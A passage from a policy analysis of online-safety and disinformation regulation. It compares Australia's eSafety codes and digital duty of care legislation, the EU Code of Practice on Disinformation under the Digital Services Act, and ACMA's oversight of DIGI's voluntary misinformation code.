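|---|---|---|
| Existing codes and standards | Industry associations, or eSafety if it refuses a code | Can disallow standards but not codes |
| Rickard's proposal, October 2024 | eSafety | Can disallow codes |
| Consultation paper, May 2026 | The minister, or eSafety at the minister's direction | Can disallow rules |
| Draft bill, September 2026 | The minister on harms, exemptions, design features and user controls; eSafety on risk assessments and complaints | Can generally disallow rules |

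Schedule 3 of the draft would end industry's drafting role by repealing the Act's entire division on codes and standards. The codes and standards would stay in force until the repeal took effect 12 months after royal assent, when the duty of care would also begin. *Digital duty of care* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mallesons, also describes the new regime as replacing the codes and standards.

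In May the government had promised that current safety standards would not fall, with the codes and standards "serving as a baseline". But the draft's transitional provisions carried over none of their duties. File storage companies, for example, would no longer have a specific duty to detect known child abuse material. eSafety would have to show that detection was reasonably practicable, taking into account the risk, the cost and the effect on privacy.

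The standards' exceptions for encryption would also disappear. Under the draft, the duty would not require action on lawful private communications between consenting adults, but that does not settle the old argument about checking everyone's private files.

The draft also raised the penalties for breaching codes and standards, but the increase would take effect on the same day the codes and standards were abolished. This may be a sign that the government had not finished working out the transition.

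### What Parliament passed

The bill changed considerably before it became law. The version introduced to Parliament had a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The government then reached a deal with the Greens. The resulting law has penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue and lets users sue platforms, according to So (2026) in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. It also lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds and requires them to prove their age to view pornography, according to Smalley (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

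The right to sue affects who decides what the rules mean. Only eSafety can enforce the codes, so a company that satisfies eSafety has little else to worry about. If users can bring their own cases, judges will also help decide what a safe service requires, whatever the company and the regulator have agreed.

Schedule 3 may not have survived these changes. The House of Representatives amended the bill before the Senate dealt with it, and the reports by So and Smalley focus on the new duties and penalties without mentioning the codes. Repeal still seems the most likely outcome because it was part of the government's published plan. The new age check for pornography also duplicates a duty in one of industry's codes, which would make sense if the codes are ending. If Parliament kept the draft's timetable, the codes and standards will apply until about the end of 2027.

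The division of rule-making between the minister and eSafety may also have changed. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has a section on the minister's powers over user controls, so at least those powers were still in the bill by then.

### Support for a duty, and doubts about this one

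Some critics of the codes welcomed the idea of a duty of care. Digital Rights Watch, which had opposed age checks on search engines, used its *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) to applaud the government for a reform that would, in principle, move the burden of safety from individuals to corporations.

Child-safety organisations had also asked for more than the codes provided. The Alannah & Madeleine Foundation and International Justice Mission were among those that told Rickard they supported enforceable Basic Online Safety Expectations. International Justice Mission also wanted the law to protect children who never use a service, such as those whose abuse others livestream. Rickard took up that point in her recommendation on children's best interests.

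Others thought the September draft was too narrow. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) pointed out that the draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct. The duty would therefore probably not cover risks to elections, media freedom or freedom of expression, which are central to the EU's Digital Services Act.

The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee recorded support for stronger regulation alongside concerns about privacy, cost, the burden on companies and the clarity of the duty. Industry codes are clearer because a company can look up its obligations. Under a general duty, it has to judge for itself what is reasonably practicable, and it may learn only in court that it judged wrongly. Companies may therefore ask for detailed rules. Rickard seems to have expected this, since she listed a request from industry among the reasons for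 eSafety to write a code.

eSafety itself had not given up on industry drafting. In September 2025, almost a year after Rickard finished her report, Julie Inman Grant was still presenting the age-restriction codes as evidence that co-regulation could succeed. But Rickard reported that eSafety and industry agreed on one fault in the system, which was that the national classification scheme no longer suited eSafety's work. That scheme determines which material the codes cover, so even the people who wrote and approved the codes were unhappy with their foundation.

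### Did the refusals of 2023 cause the change?

The refusals probably helped the case for regulator drafting by showing how much time can be lost when an industry draft fails, but they do not explain the duty of care. Lynelle Briggs found co-regulation insufficient in 2018, before eSafety refused any code under the present Act. Rickard's terms of reference included whether to add a duty of care, and by then Britain and the European Union had passed laws requiring companies to manage risks across their services. Rickard thought similar laws would reduce companies' costs and make it easier for Australia, a relatively small market, to enforce its own.

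The government's draft abolished industry's codes and also eSafety's standards, which it could have kept if it had objected mainly to industry writing the rules. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* gives a broader reason from Rickard's review: codes and standards had provided important protections but were no longer enough for the scale and complexity of online harm.

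eSafety's power to refuse codes still worked. A year before the draft bill, eSafety had persuaded industry to extend its chatbot rules to messaging apps and social networks by threatening to impose a standard. But eSafety could use this power only to improve rules about certain kinds of material.

The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 had meanwhile required the Information Commissioner to draft a Children's Online Privacy Code, without waiting for an industry draft to fail. Most of Reset Australia's respondents had preferred the Commissioner as the author. Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* noted that an exposure draft appeared in 2026. The final version must be registered by 10 December 2026. eSafety's refusals are unlikely to explain the choice of the Commissioner, since it involved a different regulator and a different Act. A more plausible explanation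 is a wider loss of confidence in industry drafting, as seen in the 2022 poll.

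## The EU disinformation code: rewritten under Commission guidance

Unlike eSafety, the European Commission cannot replace an industry code on disinformation with its own rules. In 2018 it also had no formal power to refuse one. It accepted a code that its advisory group had condemned. In 2021 it published 24 pages of guidance on how to rewrite that code, and the companies followed most of it, but each company could choose which parts of the new code to sign. When the code was about to gain legal weight in 2025, the large platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted.

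### The code of 2018

In May 2018 the Commission convened a forum of two groups to produce the code. The Working Group of online platforms, the advertising industry and major advertisers wrote the text. The Sounding Board of media organisations, academics, fact-checkers and civil society groups could only comment on it. According to the European Commission's *A draft code of practice on online disinformation* (2018), the Sounding Board asked in July for concrete commitments, measurable goals and clarity about who was promising what. Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner responsible, said she was relying on the board to improve the draft.

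The Commission published the finished *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* on 26 September. The code defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Its 15 commitments cover ad placement, political advertising, fake accounts and bots, tools for users, and research.

Many of these commitments required very little of the companies. They promised only "reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclosing "issue-based" advertising, which concerns a subject such as climate change instead of a candidate. They promised to "invest in" tools to help people judge the news, without specifying what the tools should achieve. The section on performance indicators mainly required an annual report, which "may include" details of what a company had done. Each company also chose the commitments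 it considered relevant. Twitter left out two, one on helping users judge false news and one on giving priority to reliable information.

In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), which appeared alongside the code, the board's members found no common approach, no clear commitments, no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. They concluded that the text was "by no means self-regulation" and that the platforms had not delivered a code of practice. Monique Goyens, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued in AFP's *Google, Facebook agree EU 'fake news' code of conduct* (2018) that platforms that make money from advertisements beside fake news are badly placed to tackle it.

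### Why the Commission accepted it anyway

The Commission gave its reasons that December in its *Report on the implementation of the Communication "Tackling online disinformation"* (2018). It considered the code an appropriate framework for its objectives and consistent with its principles for self-regulation and co-regulation. The first signatories, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, represented a large share of online news distribution. The Commission called the code a first step and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. It mentioned the Sounding Board's opinion but did not respond to it.

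The European Parliament elections in May 2019 were probably another reason the Commission did not reject the code. No EU law on platforms' handling of disinformation could have been ready by then, so without the code the Commission would have had no platform commitments to monitor during the campaign.

The Commission then filled some of the gaps the drafters had left by listing the information it wanted for each commitment, such as the share of political advertisements that were properly labelled and the number of bots a company had disabled, with separate figures for each country. It asked Facebook, Google and Twitter for monthly reports from January to May 2019. The Sounding Board had suggested using the election as a test, so its advice had some effect even though the code's text did not change. But the companies had already worded the commitments to suit themselves, and the Commission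 could not compel them to supply the figures.

### What went wrong in the first year

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credited the companies with some real changes. Before the 2019 election, the main platforms introduced labels and public libraries for political advertisements, the first such systems in the EU. Facebook alone carried about 444,000 political advertisements in the EU between March and September 2019, worth around €31.5 million.

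The faults fell into four groups:

- Uneven application. Companies concentrated on "imposter" websites that misrepresent who runs them, while advertising continued to fund other sites that persistently spread disinformation. On Facebook, the label on a political advertisement vanished when users shared it.
- Missing definitions. Signatories had promised to define issue-based advertising, but only Facebook did so.
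- Gaps in coverage. The code dealt poorly with methods such as stolen accounts and purchased followers. It also placed no limits on "micro-targeting", which uses personal data to show different political messages to narrow groups of voters.
- Weak oversight. Signatories had promised to select an outside organisation to review their reports, but never managed to engage one. The only sanction was expulsion, which required companies to turn on one of their peers.

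The reporting was also poor. Facebook, for example, reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but the Commission could learn little about Europe from global totals like this. Researchers' access to platform data remained "episodic and arbitrary". The national media regulators who had helped with the monitoring found the code's measures too general in content and structure, in a passage reproduced in Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

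Before anyone signed the code, the Sounding Board had told the Commission to expect much of this. It took the Commission two years to get the evidence.

### The guidance of 2021 and the code of 2022

In May 2021, the European Commission (2021) published guidance specific enough to serve as a drafting plan for the revised code. For example, the Commission wanted the largest services to report every six months, and companies to disclose policy changes on a public website within 30 days. A permanent task-force, chaired by the Commission, would keep the code up to date.

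By then the Commission had also proposed the Digital Services Act, which would require very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create for society. The guidance presented the new code as a way to prepare for those duties. This gave the companies a stronger reason to cooperate than they had in 2018, when regulation was only a possibility.

The Commission asked for a first draft that autumn. The signatories presented the finished code on 16 June 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. The original companies had revised it with a wide range of prospective signatories, and the Commission had encouraged fact-checkers and other outside experts to join. The table compares some of the Commission's demands with the results described in its own summary of the code and in a later analysis by the campaign group Democracy Reporting International.

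| What the Commission wanted in 2021 | What the 2022 code contained |
|---|---|
| A common list of manipulative techniques that no service allows | Commitment 14: a shared understanding of these techniques, with regular reviews of the list |
| Clear labels on political advertisements, and disclosure of who paid and how much | Labels, disclosure of the sponsor, spending and display period, and searchable libraries |
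| Features that help users of messaging apps to identify disinformation, without weakening encryption | Commitment 25: fact-checking labels where possible, and limits on forwarding messages |
| Standard procedures for giving researchers access to sensitive data | Commitment 27: an independent body to vet researchers and their proposals |
| Fair pay for fact-checkers, and fact-checking in every EU country and language | Work towards fair contributions, and wider coverage |
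| Half-yearly reports, a public website and a permanent task-force | All three |
| Recommendations that exclude content fact-checkers have debunked | Changes to recommender systems to limit the spread of disinformation |
| A basic set of indicators, quickly, to measure the code's overall effect on disinformation | A commitment to work towards such indicators |

The companies clearly used the guidance. The code kept nearly all of the guidance's main headings, and its limits on forwarding went further than the guidance did. The forthcoming Digital Services Act probably explains part of the result, since some commitments covered duties the platforms expected to face anyway. But the task-force, the public website and the detailed arrangements for fact-checkers closely match the Commission's plan.

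The companies softened the demands in the last two rows. The demand for limits on micro-targeting had begun to weaken earlier. In 2018 the Commission wanted to restrict targeting options for political advertising, but that year's code did not do so. By 2021 the Commission was asking mainly for valid consent and clear information about why people saw a particular advertisement. Its summary of the 2022 code mentions labels and advertising libraries but no limit on targeting.

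The most important demand that the companies weakened was a limit on opting out. The Commission had accepted that the code would be voluntary, but wanted companies to sign the commitments relevant to their services or publicly justify skipping them. Under the 2022 code, signatories still decided for themselves what to sign. Each large-platform service accepted about 77 measures on average. Some of the measures it did not accept were meant for fact-checkers or a different kind of service, so they did not apply to it.

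The Commission considered that the code as a whole met its expectations, but did not formally endorse it. It had obtained much of the wording it wanted without having the power to draft or reject the code.

### What Article 45 lets the Commission refuse

The Digital Services Act introduced a formal decision on voluntary codes, which had been missing. Under Article 45, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, assess whether a code meets the Act's criteria. A code should set out clear objectives, contain performance indicators, take account of the interests of everyone affected, and provide for regular reports on results. The first code would have had trouble meeting these criteria, which resemble the Sounding Board's complaints of 2018.

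A code that fails does not become a code of conduct under the Act. This amounts to a power to refuse the code legal status, although companies could still follow it privately. If signatories systematically break an endorsed code, the Commission and the Board can invite them to correct the breaches, and the Commission can still enforce the Act's own duties.

Endorsement matters most for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* sets out the main effects:

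1. Independent auditors check every year whether a company has kept the commitments it signed, and the company must respond to their recommendations within a month.
2. Article 35 recognises participation in a code as one way to reduce systemic risks.
3. Refusing to take part without a proper explanation can count against a company when the Commission decides whether it has broken the Act.

A broken commitment is therefore evidence that a company may have breached the Act, but not automatically a breach. This makes the EU code much weaker than an Australian industry code, which binds companies whether or not they agreed to it.

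### What the platforms dropped before the conversion

National regulators and the Commission urged the signatories in July 2024 to convert the code quickly, as Kroet reported in *Disinformation code needs formal place under DSA, regulators say*. The signatories asked for an assessment that October. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published new documents showing which measures each large platform would accept.

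Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, compared these documents with the ones from 2022. Its total of 132 measures includes four commitments that have no separate measures, each counted as one measure.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures left in January 2025 | Fact-checking measures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | Nearly all, subject to review |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | Nearly all, subject to review |
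| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | Few changes to its commitments overall |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | Few changes to its commitments overall |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | Some, if similar services keep theirs |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | None |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | None |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | None |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | None |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | None |
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | None |

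The total number of measures across all services fell by 31%, from 845 to 581. This figure understates the cuts in other areas, because companies mostly kept the measures on running the code, such as submitting reports, maintaining the website and attending the task-force. Excluding those, the average service went from about 44 measures to 25, a drop of roughly 44%. Measures on fact-checking fell the most, by 64%, followed by those on political advertising and support for researchers. Measures against fake accounts and other manipulation fell by only 11%.

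Google told the Commission that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services. It said it had other tools for judging accuracy, but did not name them in the document. Microsoft's LinkedIn said the measures were out of proportion to its risks. But in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated the risk of election misinformation as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among the ways it was reducing that risk.

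Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they do not allow it or, in Google's case, were about to stop allowing it in the EU. This is a better reason, but a company still has to decide what counts as political to enforce a ban. Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok did offer to keep publishing enforcement figures.

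Every platform also withdrew from the commitment to fund and cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, had already been working to set up that body.

Some of the companies' worries about audits were reasonable. LinkedIn complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague for an auditor to check. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code is more precise than the Act, and that each commitment has its own reporting requirements. The code can be more precise than the Act and still use some terms that are too vague to audit. A company may prefer a general legal duty that it can interpret for itself to a detailed commitment that an auditor can check.

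The approaching audits are a more convincing explanation for the cuts than politics, because they affected every company at the same time and LinkedIn cited them directly. Politics may also have contributed. On 7 January Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and companies expected the new American administration to oppose European regulation. But Meta cut its European commitments less than Google or Microsoft did, so his announcement does not explain the cuts across companies.

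### The endorsement of February 2025

The Commission and the Board endorsed the code on 13 February, three weeks after the cuts became public. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, notes that the Commission did so in an opinion and the Board in published conclusions. Both found that the code met the criteria in Article 45. The converted text has 43 commitments and still allows any signatory to withdraw.

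They attached recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), they encouraged the platforms to:

- finish the rapid response system, through which fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms to urgent threats, and extend it to all national elections and crises
- discuss their commitments in the main areas promptly in the task-force and follow up with concrete action
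- supply the data missing from their reports, including the data needed to measure the code's overall effect.

The last request concerned work the Commission had first asked for in 2021. None of the recommendations was a condition of approval, so the platforms could ignore them without the code losing its new status. The Commission did not mention in its announcement that the companies had just withdrawn from so many measures.

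The Commission may have approved the code partly because Article 45 sets criteria for the code itself, and the text still contained strong fact-checking commitments even if Google and Microsoft no longer accepted them. It also had little to gain by refusing, because it could not impose a replacement and auditors could not then have checked the promises that remained.

Only "full adherence" to the code may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk, so a company that signs up to only a few convenient measures cannot assume it has complied with the Act.

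### Do the withdrawals defeat the rewrite?

The Commission spent years getting detailed fact-checking commitments into the code, but six of the eleven services in the table now accept none of them. The other commitments are fragile, because TikTok's conditions let it drop its remaining measures if Meta does, and Meta has reserved the right to reconsider. A company can also leave the code altogether, as X, formerly Twitter, did in 2023. The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds* records a strong reaction from the Commission.

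Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network argued in Jahangir (2025), *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, that leaving the code does not release a very large platform from the Digital Services Act. If Meta replaced fact-checkers in Europe with Community Notes, which users write and rate themselves, it would have to show that the notes worked. On this view, the code has become a standard of comparison even for companies that reject it.

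That is true in law, but it moves much of the work back to the Commission. The Act does not explicitly define the systemic risks of disinformation, which was a large part of the reason for having a code. Without a signed commitment, the Commission has to judge separately whether each company's alternative is good enough, and a company that disagrees can go to court.

The Act does not protect countries outside the EU. Colette Wahlqvist of International Media Support, a media development organisation, told Jahangir that candidate countries such as Moldova and Ukraine had therefore relied heavily on the code when negotiating with platforms.

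The code has lasted better where signing places little burden on a company. WhatsApp and Messenger retained almost all of their commitments, including measures against misinformation on private messaging that go beyond what the Act would in principle require of them. The largest companies promise much less overall than they did in 2022, so the rewritten code has survived best as a description of good practice.

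### Reports, assessments and audits

The companies may have barely implemented some of the measures they dropped. Nine academics examined the first reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted under the 2022 code. According to The Journal, 55% of the answers to requests for written information were missing or incomplete. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, also found that the companies had only partly complied with their reporting duties.

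The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Norway's media regulator reached a similar conclusion about Meta. The regulator wanted more accurate reporting that also covered the non-EU countries in the European Economic Area, and an independent way to judge whether platforms' measures worked.

EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* appeared in June 2025, just before the conversion took effect. It evaluated what four companies had reported doing between January and June 2024 on Facebook and Instagram, Google Search and YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn, and TikTok. That period preceded the withdrawals, so the report assessed the companies against the larger set of promises they had made in 2022.

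EDMO found gaps in transparency, independent oversight and measurable outcomes across all the commitments. It warned that the code might remain "performative rather than impactful" without stronger enforcement. Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code* reported that most of the platforms were struggling to meet their fact-checking obligations.

EDMO has a stake in the subject, since its members include fact-checkers and it sits on the code's task force. It also relied on the companies' own accounts, so a poor result could reflect poor reporting as well as poor conduct. But its findings agree with those of the earlier studies, and the companies controlled what went into their reports.

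The reports are still useful. Democracy Reporting International points out that they have been the only source of figures on how many researchers applied to platforms for data under the Act and how many the platforms turned down.

#### The first year under audit

Auditors can examine companies' commitments from 1 July 2025, so the first full year open to audit ended on 30 June 2026. The Commission chose the date to line up with the annual audits that very large platforms already undergo. The audits provide the outside review that the companies promised in 2018 but failed to arrange.

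An audit's value depends on how auditors do the work. Mündges told Jahangir that the Act leaves platforms considerable room to set the benchmarks for their own audits, and that the Commission had given too little guidance for anyone to measure an audit's quality. Stanislav Matejka, of a network of European media regulators, wanted auditors with experience of disinformation and of how platforms work. An audit also covers only the commitments a company has signed. Google's auditors cannot fault it under the code for neglecting fact-checking measures it no longer accepts, but they can examine whether it has reduced its risks under the Act.

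In March 2026, the platforms published their first reports since the conversion, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among the companies that reported. The reports describe the companies' policies and measures, with separate chapters on elections and on crises such as the war in Ukraine. They are still the companies' own accounts, so they cannot settle the doubts EDMO raised.

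A week later the European Commission signed a €5 million grant agreement to support independent fact-checkers in the EU and beyond. Many fact-checkers depend on money from platforms. Public funding can help them keep working, but it does not oblige platforms to use their fact-checks.

### Does the code encourage censorship?

The Sounding Board thought the first code demanded too little, but others worried about how the Commission had obtained it. ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, objected in *EU: New Code of Practice on Disinformation fails to provide clear commitments* that the Commission was pressing private companies to follow its implicit wishes. The group argued that companies would comply to avoid harsher regulation, and that nothing in this process protected people's fundamental freedoms.

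The 2021 guidance changed that argument. It put the Commission's wishes in writing, where critics could challenge them, but the Commission also asked for more control over lawful speech. It wanted companies to address false information shared in good faith if it could cause significant public harm. It also wanted them to stop recommending content that fact-checkers had debunked, which leaves the post online but reduces the number of people who see it.

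Defenders of the code reply that it does not require companies to delete lawful posts. Under the 2018 text, signatories should not remove lawful content solely because someone thinks it is false. In 2021 the Commission asked companies to explain their decisions to the users affected and to let them appeal. Democracy Reporting International adds that fact-checkers have never had the power to delete posts or control recommendations, because the platforms make those decisions. It also cites Germany's ban on Holocaust denial as an example of Europe's long practice of setting limits on free speech, but this example is less helpful because the ban concerns illegal speech and most disinformation is legal.

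These replies deal well with the charge that the code orders platforms to remove posts. They do not fully answer ARTICLE 19's objection, because a platform may reduce a post's reach partly to satisfy a regulator, and the user cannot easily tell. A right of appeal helps, but the platform hears the appeal first. Events in 2025 suggest that regulatory pressure has limits, since Google and Microsoft gave up every fact-checking measure in the code and the Commission endorsed it three weeks later.

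## Australia's voluntary codes on misinformation and hate: no power to refuse

Australia's media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), can neither refuse an industry code on misinformation nor replace it with its own rules. The European Commission could at least deny the EU's disinformation code formal status. ACMA has reported on the Australian code four times since 2021 and asked for changes. DIGI, the industry association that wrote the code, made some of these changes, most of them slowly, and resisted the ones that would have bound companies most tightly. In 2024 the government introduced a bill to give ACMA powers similar to eSafety's, but had to withdraw it.

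### Why the code was voluntary

After a long inquiry into digital platforms, Australia's competition regulator recommended a mandatory code on complaints about disinformation and a regulator to monitor misinformation and news quality, as ACMA noted in a 2020 position paper. In December 2019 the government instead asked the major platforms for a voluntary code covering both subjects. It made ACMA responsible for overseeing the code's development and reporting on the platforms' measures, according to ACMA's *Report to government on the adequacy of digital platforms' disinformation and news* (2021).

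In its position paper, ACMA told the drafters that it favoured a single industry code that set outcomes and left companies to choose their methods. DIGI then commissioned a discussion paper from a university research centre, the UTS Centre for Media Transition. *Discussion Paper on an Australian Voluntary Code of Practice for Disinformation* (2020) used the EU's 2018 code as a reference point. DIGI published the paper in October 2020, consulted the public on a draft code, and launched the final version on 22 February 2021.

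DIGI took ACMA's guidance into account but did not need its approval. The *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (DIGI, 2021) describes DIGI as an association that "advocates for the interests of the digital industry", so the companies' own lobby group had the final say on the code's text.

### Choosing commitments and handling complaints

Under the code, both disinformation and misinformation are verifiably false or misleading and likely to cause harm, but disinformation also involves "inauthentic behaviour", such as networks of fake accounts. Misinformation includes false claims that ordinary users pass on, often because they believe them.

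The code has seven objectives. Every signatory must commit to reducing the risk of harm and to publishing an annual report on what it has done. The other five cover advertising revenue, the security of services, help for users in judging information, political advertising and research. Companies opt in to the commitments they consider relevant, much as they do under the European code.

DIGI set up a complaints process in October 2021. Anyone can complain that a signatory has broken a commitment, but not that it should have removed a particular post. A committee of independent members decides serious cases, and an independent reviewer checks the companies' annual reports before publication.

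The committee's best-known case concerned X. Shortly before Australia's October 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, X removed users' option to report electoral misinformation. The campaign group Reset.Tech Australia, formerly Reset Australia, complained to the committee, which found a serious breach. In November the committee withdrew X's signatory status, the heaviest sanction it had.

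The expulsion showed that the committee was willing to act against a large company. But it had little effect on X, which could keep operating in Australia without the code's commitments or its reporting duty. A regulator with the power to replace the code could have imposed rules on X whether or not X belonged to DIGI's scheme.

Reset.Tech Australia also challenged the accuracy of Meta's 2023 report. Its *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Needs More Than Industry Drafted Codes* considers when a false statement in such a report breaches the code, and whether it could also be misleading conduct under consumer law. Consumer law applies to companies whether or not they have signed a code, but using it means going to court.

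### What ACMA asked for and what it got

ACMA delivered its first report in June 2021, four months after the code's launch, and the government published the report in March 2022. ACMA welcomed the code but thought it covered too little. For example, the code dealt only with harm that was both serious and "imminent", which could exclude a false belief that causes harm over years, such as distrust of vaccines.

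DIGI reviewed the code in 2022 and amended it that December. The table compares ACMA's main requests with what followed.

| ACMA's request in June 2021 | What DIGI or the companies did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A working complaints process | DIGI opened one in October 2021 | 4 months |
| A wider definition of harm | DIGI replaced "imminent" with "credible" in December 2022 | 18 months |
| Commitments that apply unless a company opts out | DIGI kept the opt-in model in 2022 | Not adopted |
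| Coverage of private messaging | DIGI left it out in 2022, and ACMA asked again in 2023 | Not adopted in 2022 |
| Better data in annual reports | Companies made limited progress | Still incomplete after 4 years |

ACMA deserves only some of the credit for the complaints process, the quickest change, since the code had already promised one. The new definition of harm is better evidence of ACMA's influence because it fixed a specific fault ACMA had identified. Companies also gave up relatively little by adopting it, since they still decided which measures to take against harmful content.

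Under the opt-in model, a company can leave out a commitment without explaining why it does not apply. An opt-out model would require the company to defend each omission in public. The European Commission had asked for much the same thing in its 2021 guidance and did not fully get it either.

ACMA repeated its request on messaging in July 2023, this time naming Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports 'not working'*. Meta accepted measures for both services under the 2022 European code, including limits on forwarding, so it is unlikely to have considered such commitments impossible.

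The platforms' annual reports caused the longest dispute. In its second report, in 2023, ACMA found that they were "not working to provide transparency". A year later it saw "minimal if any improvement" in one part of the reporting and concluded that "Australians cannot be confident that platforms are delivering" on the code, as quoted in InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms' 'patchy' misinformation data again*. ACMA then proposed to work with the platforms on a common framework for their reports (ACMA's *Third report on digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to address disinformation* (2024)).

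ACMA's fourth report, in September 2025, was a little more positive. ACMA (2025) credited most signatories with "modest improvements" and noted that they were updating their approach to AI, including by adopting industry-wide standards for labelling content and recording its origin. It also published the companies' figures in an interactive form that researchers could use.

ACMA could not compel companies to provide the data it needed to check their claims, so outsiders checked some of them. Reset.Tech Australia's *Functioning or failing* describes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which platforms' moderation and advertising approval systems failed to reduce the risk of spreading misinformation. The group also found strong discrepancies with what platforms had said in their reports. Reset.Tech campaigns for tougher regulation, so it had a reason to look for failures. Experiments of this kind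 can show that a company's description of its own system is unreliable, but not how often the system works.

ACMA (2024) reported that 75% of Australians were concerned about misinformation, up from 69% in 2022. People may be more concerned because they hear more about the problem, so the rise does not prove that the code failed.

### The bill of 2024

In its first report, ACMA had asked for the power to collect information from platforms, and for reserve powers to register codes and make standards. In March 2022 the Coalition government promised to legislate, but it lost office two months later. Its Labor successor published a draft bill in June 2023, revised it after heavy criticism, and introduced the new version in September 2024.

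The Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill would have worked in stages:

1. ACMA could require platforms to keep records and supply information about misinformation on their services.
2. Industry could draft a code and submit it to ACMA for registration, which would make the code binding.
3. If a code was missing or inadequate, ACMA could make a standard.

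Breaking a code could have cost a company up to 2% of its global turnover, and breaking a standard up to 5%. The arrangement resembled the one for online safety, under which eSafety had replaced two refused codes with its own standards three months earlier.

The bill covered content that was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive and likely to cause or contribute to serious harm, for example to an election or to public health. It exempted professional news, satire and parody. ACMA could not have ordered a platform to remove a particular post, and the rules could have required platforms to remove content only if it was disinformation spread through inauthentic behaviour.

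Critics thought these limits did not protect free speech well enough. A platform that could be fined heavily for weak systems, but not for suppressing lawful posts, would have had a reason to suppress too much. Platforms would also have had to judge what was false on subjects where official advice changes, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Critics objected separately to the news exemption because it would have given a newspaper columnist more protection than a member of the public who made the same claim.

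The argument about fines is the hardest to answer. The ban on removal orders would have stopped ACMA from censoring posts directly, but ACMA could still have put platforms under the indirect pressure that ARTICLE 19 had criticised in the European code. This objection applies much less to the power to collect information, which would have let ACMA check companies' claims about their systems without setting rules about speech.

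Supporters of the bill emphasized that power. ACMA urged Parliament to pass it, warning that AI and elections around the world could make the problem worse. eSafety's Julie Inman Grant told a Senate inquiry that asking technology companies how they enforce "their own declared house rules" did not seem unreasonable. In her *Combatting misinformation and disinformation inquiry opening statement*, she compared this to testing whether cars are roadworthy.

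The House of Representatives passed the bill on 7 November 2024, but the government did not have a majority in the Senate. The Coalition opposed the bill even though it had promised ACMA similar powers in 2022, and the Greens and several independents would not support it. On 24 November the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, withdrew the bill, saying it could not pass the Senate.

The government did not try to save the information powers in a smaller bill at the time, and ACMA kept the role it had held since 2019.

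### DIGI's proposal to narrow the code

Less than a year after the bill's withdrawal, DIGI began another review of the code. Its discussion paper proposed limiting the code to disinformation, arguing that people disagree in good faith about what counts as misinformation. The *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, a response to that review, argued strongly against reducing the code's scope.

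The change would remove much of what the code was written to cover. Most people who share a false claim about a vaccine or an election are not running fake accounts, so their posts would fall outside the code. ACMA can object, but it cannot block DIGI's change or restore the deleted parts.

The timing fits the theory that companies regulate themselves more when they expect the state to step in. DIGI widened the definition of harm in 2022, while both main parties were promising legislation, and proposed to narrow the code after the 2024 bill failed. But the politics of misinformation had also changed. Meta was dropping its American fact-checkers, and the response to the bill had shown that many Australians distrusted any official role in deciding what is false. DIGI might have proposed the same change even if the bill had still been before Parliament.

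By the time of the fourth report, the code had eight signatories, which ACMA's *Disinformation and misinformation* lists as Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch. X was still not a signatory. The duty of care that Parliament passed in November 2026 may not fill the gap, since the September draft probably did not cover risks to elections.

### The online hate code

In evidence to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion in July 2026, Inman Grant asked for a voluntary code on online hate to become mandatory. She said her existing powers were like "a fly swatter to kill a swarm of killer bees". The commission is a public inquiry that followed the attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025.

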